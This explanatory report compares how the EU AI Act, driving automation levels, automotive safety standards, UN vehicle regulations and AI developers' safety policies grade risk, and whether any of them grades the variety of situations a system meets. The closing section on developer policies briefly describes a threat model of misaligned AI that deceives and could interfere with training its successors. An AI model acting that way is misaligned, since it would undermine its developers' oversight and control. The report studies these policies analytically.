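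The Act gives little support to the proxy claim that people who write risk tiers treat danger as a sign of difficulty. The Commission justifies the high-risk tier by the serious consequences the listed uses can have, not by how hard the tasks are. The recital on the list also treats severity and probability as separate considerations. But Gasiola and colleagues found no method for calculating risk in any official document, from the 2021 impact assessment to the recent guidelines. So outsiders can't check whether legislators estimated the probability of harm for each use or assumed it was high enough.

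### One interaction or a year of use

Even an agreed formula would give different answers depending on what counts as an event. Gasiola and colleagues compare this to a forecast of a 40% chance of rain. The day may well stay dry if the figure covers the whole day, but some rain is almost certain by evening if it applies to each minute.

Suppose that any one conversation with a chatbot has a negligible probability of causing harm, such as one in a million. If people have 10 million conversations with it in a year, the probability that at least one causes harm is over 99.99%. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media, where each post may have only a slight effect on a user's mental health but the effects can add up.

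The yearly probability depends on reach, but it quickly stops being informative as reach grows. With 10 million conversations a year, this chatbot would cause about ten harms, and with 10 billion, about 10,000. The probability of at least one harm is practically 100% in both cases, so a regulator would learn more from the expected total. Neither figure measures scenario diversity, since even a meter reader accumulates errors if it processes 10 million photographs a year. Diversity affects how confident anyone can be in the one-in-a-million estimate.

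Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever method makes their systems look safest. A company might assign zero probability to any harm it hasn't observed, which would give it a reason to collect as little data as possible. A regulator could reverse that incentive by requiring the 3/n upper bound, because a company with a clean record could then lower its estimate only by testing more. Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations of probability.

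If the four exceptions are exhaustive, though, a company can't leave the high-risk tier by showing that harm is unlikely. It would have to describe its system's purpose or role differently. That description matters most for products that people can use for almost anything.

### Where a consumer chatbot lands

Annex III doesn't list general chatbots, so their tier depends on how their providers present them. Under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, a system's purpose includes high-risk uses, which makes the system high-risk, if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude those uses. The European Commission applies this particularly where people could foreseeably use the system for high-risk purposes. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if, for example, the company's advertising shows a manager using the chatbot to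 rank job applicants.

A chatbot can therefore be in a higher tier because its provider claims a broader range of uses for it. Two identical chatbots with identical users could be in different tiers because one company clearly rules out hiring and credit decisions in all its materials and the other doesn't. Despite the exclusion, a manager could still use the first company's chatbot to screen CVs.

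Breadth also affects a system's tier only when it includes a listed use. A chatbot whose provider excludes everything in Annex III can still answer questions about debt, a letter to a landlord or chest pain. The variety of those questions does not affect its tier, although marketing it for medical purposes could bring it under the product route. An ordinary consumer chatbot with clear exclusions usually has transparency duties.

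*The Commission reviewed its AI list* (Smith, 2026) reports that even self-help therapy chatbots remain outside the high-risk tier, and that the Commission decided to monitor them and collect more evidence. Some US states have separate laws on companion chatbots. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that members of an EU advisory forum discussed AI companions as a possible subject for their work in November.

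The European Commission has limited power to add such products to the list. According to its review, it can add a use on its own only if that use falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. It must also consider how widely people are likely to use the system. But general conversation isn't one of the eight areas, and the Commission doesn't have to review the areas until August 2028. Many national governments told it that they saw no need to change the list yet, since the high-risk rules had not begun to apply.

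This supports one part of the neglect claim. Even if ordinary conversations with chatbots turned out to cause substantial harm, the Commission couldn't put chatbots in general into the high-risk tier without new legislation. But the high-risk requirements might not have prevented that harm.

### The separate rules for general-purpose models

The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models depend more directly on breadth. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, describes the Act as regulating systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability. The Commission's 2021 proposal graded uses, and Parliament and the member states' governments added the chapter on models during negotiations.

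The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its ability to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model that can only transcribe speech does not meet the definition, however much computing power its developer used to train it. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy on copyright.

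Article 51 adds a stricter tier for models with "systemic risk". A model belongs there if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations that computers perform. Recital 111 describes compute as one approximation of what a model can do. The Commission can also put a model in this tier using the criteria in Annex XIII. They include

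- the model's size, training data and compute
- the kinds of input and output it handles
- how many tasks it can perform without further training, and how well it can learn new ones
- its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

The number of tasks a model could do is the criterion closest to scenario diversity, but it doesn't measure the range of situations a deployed system actually meets. If a company used the same general-purpose model in an open-ended chatbot and in a program that only reads gas meters, the model's grade would be the same for both.

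Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers singles out four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. A model's breadth helps bring it under scrutiny, but much of that scrutiny goes to the gravest failures. The code gives less attention to bad advice about a tenancy or a tax form, even though such errors may be far more common.

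Breadth and reach also affect who supervises a system. The 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex gives the Commission's AI Office sole authority, with some exceptions, over systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. The Commission also supervises AI within very large online platforms and search engines, and the amendment cites their reach and potential for large societal harms as reasons. The AI Office would therefore usually supervise a popular chatbot built on its developer's own model, even if the chatbot had only transparency duties.

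The table shows where the four example deployments land. The number of situations that each one meets doesn't determine any of their tiers.

| Deployment | Likely tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gas meter reader | No specific duties | Reading meters for billing isn't a listed use or a safety function |
| Retinal screener | High-risk | It takes the product route as a medical device |
| Consumer chatbot | Transparency duties, or high-risk | The tier depends on whether its provider clearly excludes listed uses |
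| Driverless taxi | High-risk, mainly under vehicle law | It takes the product route, but few of the Act's own articles apply to vehicles |

### When the rules apply

The Act has been in force since August 2024, but none of the high-risk requirements apply yet. The 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* and the amendment itself give these dates:

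| Date | Rules that begin to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the first eight practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for new general-purpose models, with two more years for older ones |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images |
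| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products |

If a type of system was on the market before the cut-off date, companies may also keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. New customers could use any other exempt system in many new situations without any change in its design.

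The classification guidelines are late too. Article 6 gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish them, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May, and took comments until 23 July. It had not published a final version by late November. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission planned to adopt one by the end of the year. The Future of Privacy Forum gives August 2027 as the deadline for the guidelines, but the amendment sets that date for guidance on how regulated products can comply. The chatbot's tier depends on paragraph 12, which could still change.

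### The case for grading severity first

Laws that put severity before probability are easiest to defend where fundamental rights are at stake. On this view, rights limit what companies and governments may do, and an action that might violate them isn't permissible just because a violation is unlikely. Gasiola and colleagues argue that when a system intrudes on the core of a right, the harm outweighs any purpose the system serves, although strict requirements might be justified instead of a ban if the harm is very unlikely.

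Many rights violations also require no failure. A camera that identifies everyone in a public square intrudes on their privacy even if it gets every name right. Because normal use causes the harm, testing the system in more situations wouldn't remove it. The argument is weaker for the retinal screener, where the harm comes from mistakes. A regulator who ignores how likely those mistakes are could spend as much effort on an excellent screener as on a poor one.

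Severity is also often easier to judge in advance than probability. Estimating probability may require billions of records or long trials, and some of the worst harms have never happened. Severity can be hard to measure too, since a loss of privacy may leave no visible trace and an owner may value property far above its market price. But legislators don't need exact figures to set a threshold. They only need to judge that some harms are worse than others, such as an unfair refusal of a job compared with a bad recipe. Courts make similar comparisons whenever they weigh one right against another.

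That convenience has a drawback for open-ended systems. Their failure rates are among the hardest to estimate, and severity-first grading doesn't require anyone to estimate them unless the stakes are high enough. Critics have proposed alternatives, such as the scenario-based method of Novelli and colleagues.

Lists give companies and citizens certainty. Before it builds a product, a company can check whether the intended use is on the list, and the answer should be the same in every member state. The European Commission adds that a closed list spares most systems in the eight areas from unnecessary burdens. A grade based on scenario diversity would require usage data, which a new product doesn't have. The grade could also change as people found new uses for the product.

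The certainty is greatest for narrow products with one obvious purpose. For a general chatbot, it depends on whether a supervisor finds the provider's exclusions clear and consistent enough. The draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk are about 450 paragraphs long.

### South Korea and Colorado

Other general AI laws also grade by area of use. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, places extra duties on "high-impact" AI. These are systems that may significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields such as energy, health care, hiring and lending. Like EU law, the act sets separate safety duties for systems trained with a very large amount of compute.

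Colorado's 2024 AI law, which the state postponed before it took effect, dealt with discrimination. Its high-risk tier covered systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about matters such as a person's job, loan, housing or health care. Like the EU's law, it exempted narrow procedural tasks. It also exempted chatbots that gave people information under a policy against discriminatory or harmful content, unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. A chatbot could answer questions on many subjects without entering the high-risk tier, but helping to decide one person's loan application could put it there.

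## What do driving automation levels grade?

Carmakers, journalists and legislators describe automated driving by a level from 0 to 5, a scale better known than any in AI law. The levels come from J3016, a document that the engineering association SAE International first published in 2014 and now issues jointly with the standards body ISO. A higher level doesn't necessarily mean a safer or cleverer car. The levels don't depend on how much harm a failure could do. They take some account of the range of situations a system meets, but only at the top of the scale.

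### What the levels record

The April 2021 edition of J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, divides the work of driving between a person and a machine. The "dynamic driving task" consists of steering, controlling speed, and watching for and responding to objects and events, but not choosing a destination. "Fallback" is the response when the system breaks down or is about to leave its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its makers designed it for. A person may then take over the driving, or the person or system may stop the car safely, for example on the hard shoulder.

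A feature's level depends on whether it controls steering, speed, or both at once, whether it also watches the road and responds, whether it performs the fallback, and whether its ODD has limits.

| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
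| 2 | Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional | System | System | Person who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | High | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

None of these criteria concerns the car's speed or what happens to a pedestrian if the system fails. A Level 2 feature may steer at 70 miles an hour, while a Level 4 feature may only park the car at walking pace. Automatic emergency braking can save lives, but a car that has it may still be at Level 0, because the system brakes only for a moment and the driver does all the driving.

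The levels don't measure performance either. Manufacturers assign them according to how they intend a feature to work, and J3016 says that no set of tests could conclusively verify a level. A Level 5 feature doesn't automatically drop to Level 4 when it meets a road it can't handle. Someone who falls asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car still counts as its "fallback-ready user". Two taxis could crash at very different rates and both be Level 4.

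The definitions may soon change. ISO's equivalent document, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), has the status "to be revised". According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, a UN working group has "SAE J3016-2026" on its agenda for 7–11 December 2026, so a new edition is probably out or close. The 2021 revision mainly clarified the difference between Levels 3 and 4, as SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) explains.

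### Two axes in one number

J3016 acknowledges that its levels combine, "for simplicity", the system's role with the conditions in which the system performs that role. It calls the two "orthogonal", meaning that either can change without the other. For example, one adaptive cruise control may work only at low speeds and another at all speeds, but both are Level 1. J3016 therefore requires an accurate description of a feature to include both its level and its ODD, and calls the pair a "usage specification".

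People usually quote only the level, which hides most of the differences in scenario diversity. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades. They follow a fixed course, and barriers keep everything else out. Waymo's taxis are also at Level 4, but they drive on city streets among cyclists, roadworks and delivery vans. J3016 compares the enclosed shuttle with a Level 3 car that drives on open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather, and describes the car as a much harder technical problem. A system at a lower level can therefore have a harder task and meet more varied situations.

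Only the step to Level 5 requires a wider ODD. A Level 5 system must be able to drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled person reasonably could. But the system may stop for floods, glare ice or a white-out, and its manufacturer may keep it within one country for legal or business reasons. The step can also be small. A Level 4 taxi that covered every road in a country but stopped in heavy fog would meet nearly as many kinds of situation as a Level 5 one. The gap between that taxi and an airport shuttle, which is also at Level 4, is far larger.

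The lower steps change how much the system must handle alone, while what happens on the road stays the same. A Level 2 feature can't recognise some events, so the driver has to watch for them. At Level 3, the system must respond to events within its ODD by itself, and call for help in good time if it is about to leave that domain. At Level 4, it must also cope with its own breakdowns. Developers of a Level 2 feature can, at least on paper, leave the oddest cases to the driver. A Level 4 taxi has to handle them itself, although a remote assistant may advise it, for example by confirming that the object in its lane is an empty bag.

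An ODD can also limit the situations a system encounters. Under J3016, Level 3 and 4 features should monitor their own limits and not operate outside them. A feature designed for slow motorway traffic in fair weather shouldn't engage on a country lane in snow. Most chatbots have weaker limits, because a provider's terms of service may exclude a use that the chatbot will still help with.

But an ODD sets conditions and doesn't list the events that can happen within them. One of J3016's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles an hour. Those limits exclude many hazards, but a dog can still run into the road. A manufacturer may also choose an ODD for commercial reasons, such as where it expects to find customers, so a narrow ODD doesn't prove that a system would fail outside it.

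### How the levels became a scale of progress

J3016 describes its levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal", so the numbers are labels, like bus route numbers. It denies that Level 4 is "better" than Level 3 and rules out fractional levels such as 2.5. It also warns against calling a feature "unsafe" because the feature doesn't meet the definition of a particular level.

The design of J3016 encourages readers to see the levels as a ranking. The numbers run in order, and the names rise from "partial" to "full". SAE based the levels on a scheme that the German Federal Highway Research Institute published in 2013. J3016 lists SAE's changes to that scheme, including describing distinctions that give a "step-wise progression through the levels".

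SAE's publicity went further. SAE International's *SAE updates J3016 automated driving graphic* (2019) reports that when SAE released a chart of the levels for the general public, its director of ground vehicle standards spoke of how the features relate to consumers' "increased safety and convenience". Governments also gave the levels official weight. The US Department of Transportation used them in its policy on automated vehicles, and the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking credits the department with making J3016 the de facto global standard.

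Regulators have since attached duties to the levels. A regulation on driver assistance on EUR-Lex uses Levels 3 to 5 to identify the systems that may let a driver disengage from driving. China published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and 4 systems on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it takes effect for new types of vehicle on 1 July 2027. The standard requires a Level 3 car to carry out a manoeuvre that minimises the risk if the person in it fails to take over.

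In rules like these, a level works as a risk tier because it carries fixed duties. Drawing a line at Level 3 makes sense for safety, since from that level up there may be nobody watching the road. But that line depends on who would catch a mistake, not on how many kinds of mistake are possible.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has proposed four modes as an alternative. They describe what the person in the car has to do:

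- *Assistive:* the person drives and the system helps.
- *Supervised:* the car steers and controls its speed while the person watches the road.
- *Automated:* the car drives and the person needn't watch, but may still have duties such as taking over on request.
- *Autonomous:* the car drives and nobody inside has any responsibility for the driving.

These names would help a driver who doesn't know whether "Level 2" means that it is all right to read a phone.

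Defenders of J3016 can fairly reply that it is a vocabulary and was never meant as a safety standard. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a history that SAE published for the tenth anniversary, traces it to an effort to give engineers common terms. J3016 itself states that it imposes no requirements and implies no judgement of how well a system performs. But this doesn't defend the laws and advertisements that treat its levels as grades. Koopman's modes would make a driver's duties clearer, but they wouldn't separate the airport shuttle from the city taxi, because both are autonomous.

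Driving levels therefore don't support the claim that people who write risk tiers use danger as a proxy for difficulty, because SAE didn't set out to grade either one. People who misread the levels usually treat the machine's share of the driving as a measure of its safety or ability.

### How ISO 26262 grades a hazard

The car industry does have a standard for grading danger, ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems. Engineers pair each malfunction with the driving situations in which it could happen, and rate each pair for severity, exposure and controllability. Exposure is how likely the driving situation is, and controllability is whether drivers or other people nearby could still avoid the harm.

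| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Almost inconceivable | Generally controllable |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low | At least 99% of people could avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, with survival probable | Low: under 1% of driving time | 90% to 99% could |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, with survival uncertain, or death | Medium: 1% to 10% | Fewer than 90% could |
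| 4 | – | High: over 10% | – |

The three classes determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, where D has the strictest requirements. The standard gives the levels in a table, but if none of the classes is 0, adding the three numbers gives the same result: 7 is A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D. A sum below 7 requires only ordinary quality management.

For example, a fault could lock a car's rear wheels on an icy bend. The crash could kill someone, so the severity is S3. If the car spends less than 1% of its driving time on icy bends, the exposure is E2. Few drivers could recover from the skid, so the controllability is C3. The sum is 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, and the grade is B. If the same fault were just as dangerous and as hard to control on any main road, the exposure would be E4 and the grade would be D.

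In the formula for expected harm, severity corresponds to s and exposure to p, while controllability adjusts for harm that people can still prevent. The grade determines how much work engineers must do to keep the failure rate f low, but f isn't an input to the grade. For random hardware faults at grade D, for example, the standard's target is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of operation. Leaving f out of the grade makes sense because engineers assign the grade early in development, before there is a finished system whose failures they could count.

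ISO 26262 considers severity and probability together, while the EU's AI Act seems to grade severity first and consider probability only afterwards. Under ISO 26262, a hazard that could kill someone (S3) gets no ASIL if the situation is rare enough (E1) and most drivers could cope (C2), because the sum is only 6.

Exposure is rated for one situation and doesn't reflect how many kinds of situation there are, which creates a problem for varied deployments. For example, a fault might be deadly and uncontrollable on slippery roads, which make up 8% of driving time. If engineers treat slippery roads as a single situation, the exposure is E3 and the grade is C. If they divide slippery roads into ten equally common situations, such as ice on a bend and wet leaves on a hill, each makes up 0.8% of driving time. The exposure then falls to E2 and the grade to B, even though the car and the roads are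 the same.

ISO 26262 prohibits engineers from describing situations in so much detail that the grade drops inappropriately, but it leaves them to judge how much detail is too much. The more varied a deployment is, the easier it is to describe each situation in it as rare. Adding up the exposures of all the situations in which a fault is dangerous would solve that problem, but only for the situations the engineers have listed.

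### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

Another gap in ISO 26262 is that a system can cause a crash without any malfunction. A camera and its software may work exactly as their designers intended and still mistake the side of a white lorry for bright sky. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with this kind of hazard under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It divides scenarios according to whether developers know about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them:

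| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The system copes, and developers have evidence that it does | Developers know of the problem and must reduce the risk |
| **Unknown** | The system would cope, but nobody has checked | Nobody has found the problem yet |

The aim is to make both groups of hazardous scenarios, known and unknown, small enough for the remaining risk to be acceptable. Developers can address a known hazard by improving the sensors or software, or by narrowing the ODD so that the car no longer encounters the scenario. Narrowing the ODD reduces risk by reducing scenario diversity. They have to find an unknown hazard before they can address it, and they search through road tests, simulation and studies of past crashes.

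This division is much closer to scenario diversity than a driving level or an ASIL is. The unseen share is the estimated fraction of future cases that will be of kinds nobody has met. It is roughly the probability that the next case comes from the bottom row. Only part of that row is hazardous, so a large unseen share isn't necessarily a large danger.

But ISO 21448 gives developers a process, with no scale from A to D for the size of the unknown groups. Developers set a criterion for acceptable risk and collect evidence that the system meets it. A few months of operation might reveal nearly every kind of event on an enclosed track, but it takes far longer in a city. By the 3/n rule, a type of crash that had never occurred in Waymo's 270 million driverless miles could still happen as often as once every 90 million miles. That bound also assumes that the cars and their surroundings stay the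 same, but they change when a company updates its software or enters a new city.

### The UN regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved two regulations on automated driving systems. Their technical requirements match, and there are two because the forum works under two treaties with different members. Neither regulation sorts the systems into levels or grades with different duties.

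One is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reproduces the record of the vote, in which China, the EU, the United States and nine others voted in favour, and Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. The regulation doesn't bind drivers or carmakers directly. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each member is expected to start bringing all or part of such a regulation into national law. A member that finds it can't do so must tell the forum why.

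The other is a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. It isn't in force yet. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives members six months to object, so the regulation can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. It will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the members object.

Both regulations rely on a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, describes this as a "structured, evidence-based argument" that a vehicle is safe enough to sell. It must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives a competent human driver as the benchmark. The manufacturer must also have a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on public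 roads, and monitor it after sale. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's delegate told the forum in March that the drafts rely on these elements more than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

A safety case has to cover the system's ODD, so a more varied ODD takes more work. A company with a shuttle on a closed track can devote much of its argument to the barriers and the brakes, while a taxi company has to provide evidence about cyclists, roadworks, emergency vehicles and much else. Siddartha Khastgir, who works on safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, calls the approach "use-case agnostic" in the university's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). The same requirements apply to both companies, but the taxi company needs more evidence to meet them.

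Negotiators have found it hard to define that range of situations. In April 2026, WMG, an engineering department at the University of Warwick, proposed new wording for a passage of the safety-case guidance that used the phrase "no new behaviours or traffic flows". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), WMG wanted the passage to mention traffic density and new types of moving element too. It also pointed out that the definition of an ODD doesn't cover how traffic behaves. Two cities with the same kinds of road, weather and speed limit could therefore fit the same ODD even if their drivers treat red lights very differently.

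The animal welfare group Sentient Futures raised a similar question in May by asking that animals count as "other road users". According to the same record of the negotiations, the experts noted that the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. Some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the experts put off the decision. Anyone counting kinds of situation has to settle questions like this one, and the answer can change the count.

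Monitoring after sale deals with situations that nobody foresaw. If a car encounters a new kind of event and the manufacturer reports it, the event moves from the unknown row of ISO 21448's table to the known one. This should work well for crashes, which leave physical evidence, but may work less well for near misses that neither the car nor its passengers noticed.

For the vehicles they cover, the regulations largely replace a grade with an argument specific to each domain. An earlier EU regulation (available on EUR-Lex) already required manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to document that their systems were free of unreasonable risk "in the relevant scenarios", but most of the large car-making countries now support the approach.

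The levels still affect who has to make the argument. Under J3016, an automated driving system is one at Level 3, 4 or 5. A Level 2 feature that steers through a whole city while its driver watches comes under separate driver-assistance rules, even though it may meet the same streets and cyclists as a driverless taxi. The levels also remain in national law. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China led the drafting of the global regulation's core contents, but that its own standards add more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4.

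A safety case is also harder to check than a grade, because the manufacturer writes it and an official has to notice what it leaves out. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the British delegate told Switzerland, in answer to its question, that the regulation's rules on the competence of approval authorities wouldn't apply to countries that merely accept another country's approval. Much therefore depends on the authority that examines the case first.

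The benchmark is unsettled too, because the working group still has assessments of a "competent and careful" driver on its agenda for December. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, calls the regulations a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

A safety case also doesn't show an authority how to divide its time. An authority that receives 50 of them must decide, before reading them all, which to examine most closely, and a grade is meant to help with that decision. The authority could use an ASIL to identify the most dangerous faults and a description of the ODD to get a rough idea of how varied the situations are, but the regulations don't combine the two into an order of priority.

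## What do AI developers' deployment policies grade?

The leading AI developers also rely on thresholds and written safety arguments, but they apply them to models before anyone knows all the ways people will use those models. Their policies include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4 since July), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025; version 2) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026; version 3.1 since April). All three companies mainly grade what a model could help cause, above all catastrophic harm, and don't grade how varied its use will be.

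Many developers published deployment policies after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, as Caputo and colleagues recount. Companies at the summit promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the companies adequately reduced them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists capability thresholds as a common element.

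### Which harms count

OpenAI gives the most exact definition. A severe harm is one that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- *Plausible:* there is a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- *Measurable:* tests can follow the capability closely.
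- *Severe:* the harm could reach the size just described.
- *Net new:* nobody could do the same thing with the tools of about 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable:* people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to put it right.

Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

The fifth criterion excludes a lot of harm from everyday use. Suppose a chatbot's bad financial advice costs a billion users $300 each over a year. The total, $300 billion, is large enough to count as severe. But the losses build up slowly, and the company could correct the chatbot and compensate its users, so the risk probably wouldn't qualify.

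Anthropic defines catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, but doesn't put a figure on them. Its four thresholds concern known chemical and biological weapons, new ones that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, automated research, and misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. Misaligned AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

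Google DeepMind tracks chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and risks from misalignment and automated AI research. Google DeepMind (2025) described an earlier version of its framework as addressing risks "in proportion to their severity". In April 2026 the company added a lower grade in some of these areas for risks that are "significant" but not yet "severe".

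The companies disagree about manipulation, which can happen through ordinary conversation. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI had stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said persuasion doesn't fit its criteria. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He agreed that society also has to respond to persuasive AI, but didn't think this excused OpenAI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that uses the EU's term "systemic risk", does give harmful manipulation its own risk tiers.

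### What triggers safeguards

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model is High for biology if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat by itself when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one. If it hasn't yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model needs, it must halt development.

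OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026. It had never given any model that grade before. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI described stronger safeguards for Astra's release. Two weeks earlier, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were reaching thresholds that dated mostly from 2023.

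Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets each "critical capability level" at the minimum capability a model would need to cause harm in one of those ways. "Alert thresholds" below each level are meant to give the company time to respond. Its framework requires a safety case for a model that reaches a critical level and counts a model that reaches none as an acceptable risk.

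Anthropic used to attach a fixed list of controls to each level, but found this too rigid for future models. It now asks what a developer would have to argue convincingly at each threshold. A model crosses the threshold for automated research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic would also treat the threshold as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubled, plausibly because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further.

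A model reaches a higher grade under these thresholds by succeeding at dangerous tasks, and the same improvement may make it fail less often at ordinary ones. So the thresholds don't use danger as a proxy for difficulty, contrary to the proxy claim. Where the danger is misuse, harm happens when the model does what a malicious user wants, so a model that gives unreliable advice about medicines could get a lower grade than one that gives excellent advice.

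### How binding the triggers are

Developers adopted all three policies voluntarily, although GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a research institute's analysis, credits such frameworks with laying a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. The analysis also notes that Anthropic once committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

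Anthropic still commits to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations. The first is when it has a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and a clear lead over competitors. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic hasn't yet matched.

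OpenAI's wording is firmer, since the company says it won't deploy a model rated High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. But the LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure the company has to be. OpenAI's leaders can also reject the recommendations of its internal safety group.

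Google DeepMind requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable". For misuse, it can consider whether other companies' models are similarly capable and have few protections, in which case one more such model adds little risk. This is reasonable for a single company, but if every developer reasons this way, the total risk could rise without any of them judging its own risk unacceptable.

In practice, the threshold for intolerable risk depends on both a model's capability and the company's judgement of whether it has reduced the risk enough. An outsider can check the capability more easily than the judgement.

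### When the setting changes the result

The setting of a deployment affects these grades. Anthropic's table lists "capability or usage" thresholds, and the one for misaligned AI depends heavily on usage. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity for autonomous action and deception. Anthropic expects such systems to appear first inside AI companies, where they could interfere with the training of their successors, and later in governments. A model could therefore cross this threshold in one organisation but not in another.

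Anthropic also adjusts safeguards to users. Its page about the policy (Anthropic, 2026) describes an October 2024 plan to vet partners who need looser safeguards by checking how trustworthy they are and how beneficial their use would be. OpenAI requires protection against misuse when it releases a model that is High for cybersecurity, and protection against misalignment when its own staff use such a model at large scale. Google DeepMind considers the scope of a deployment when it judges misuse, and it may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers.

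But these distinctions concern who has access and how much damage they or the model could do. None of them would use the range of situations each deployment encounters to distinguish a system that reads gas meters from a consumer chatbot built on the same model.

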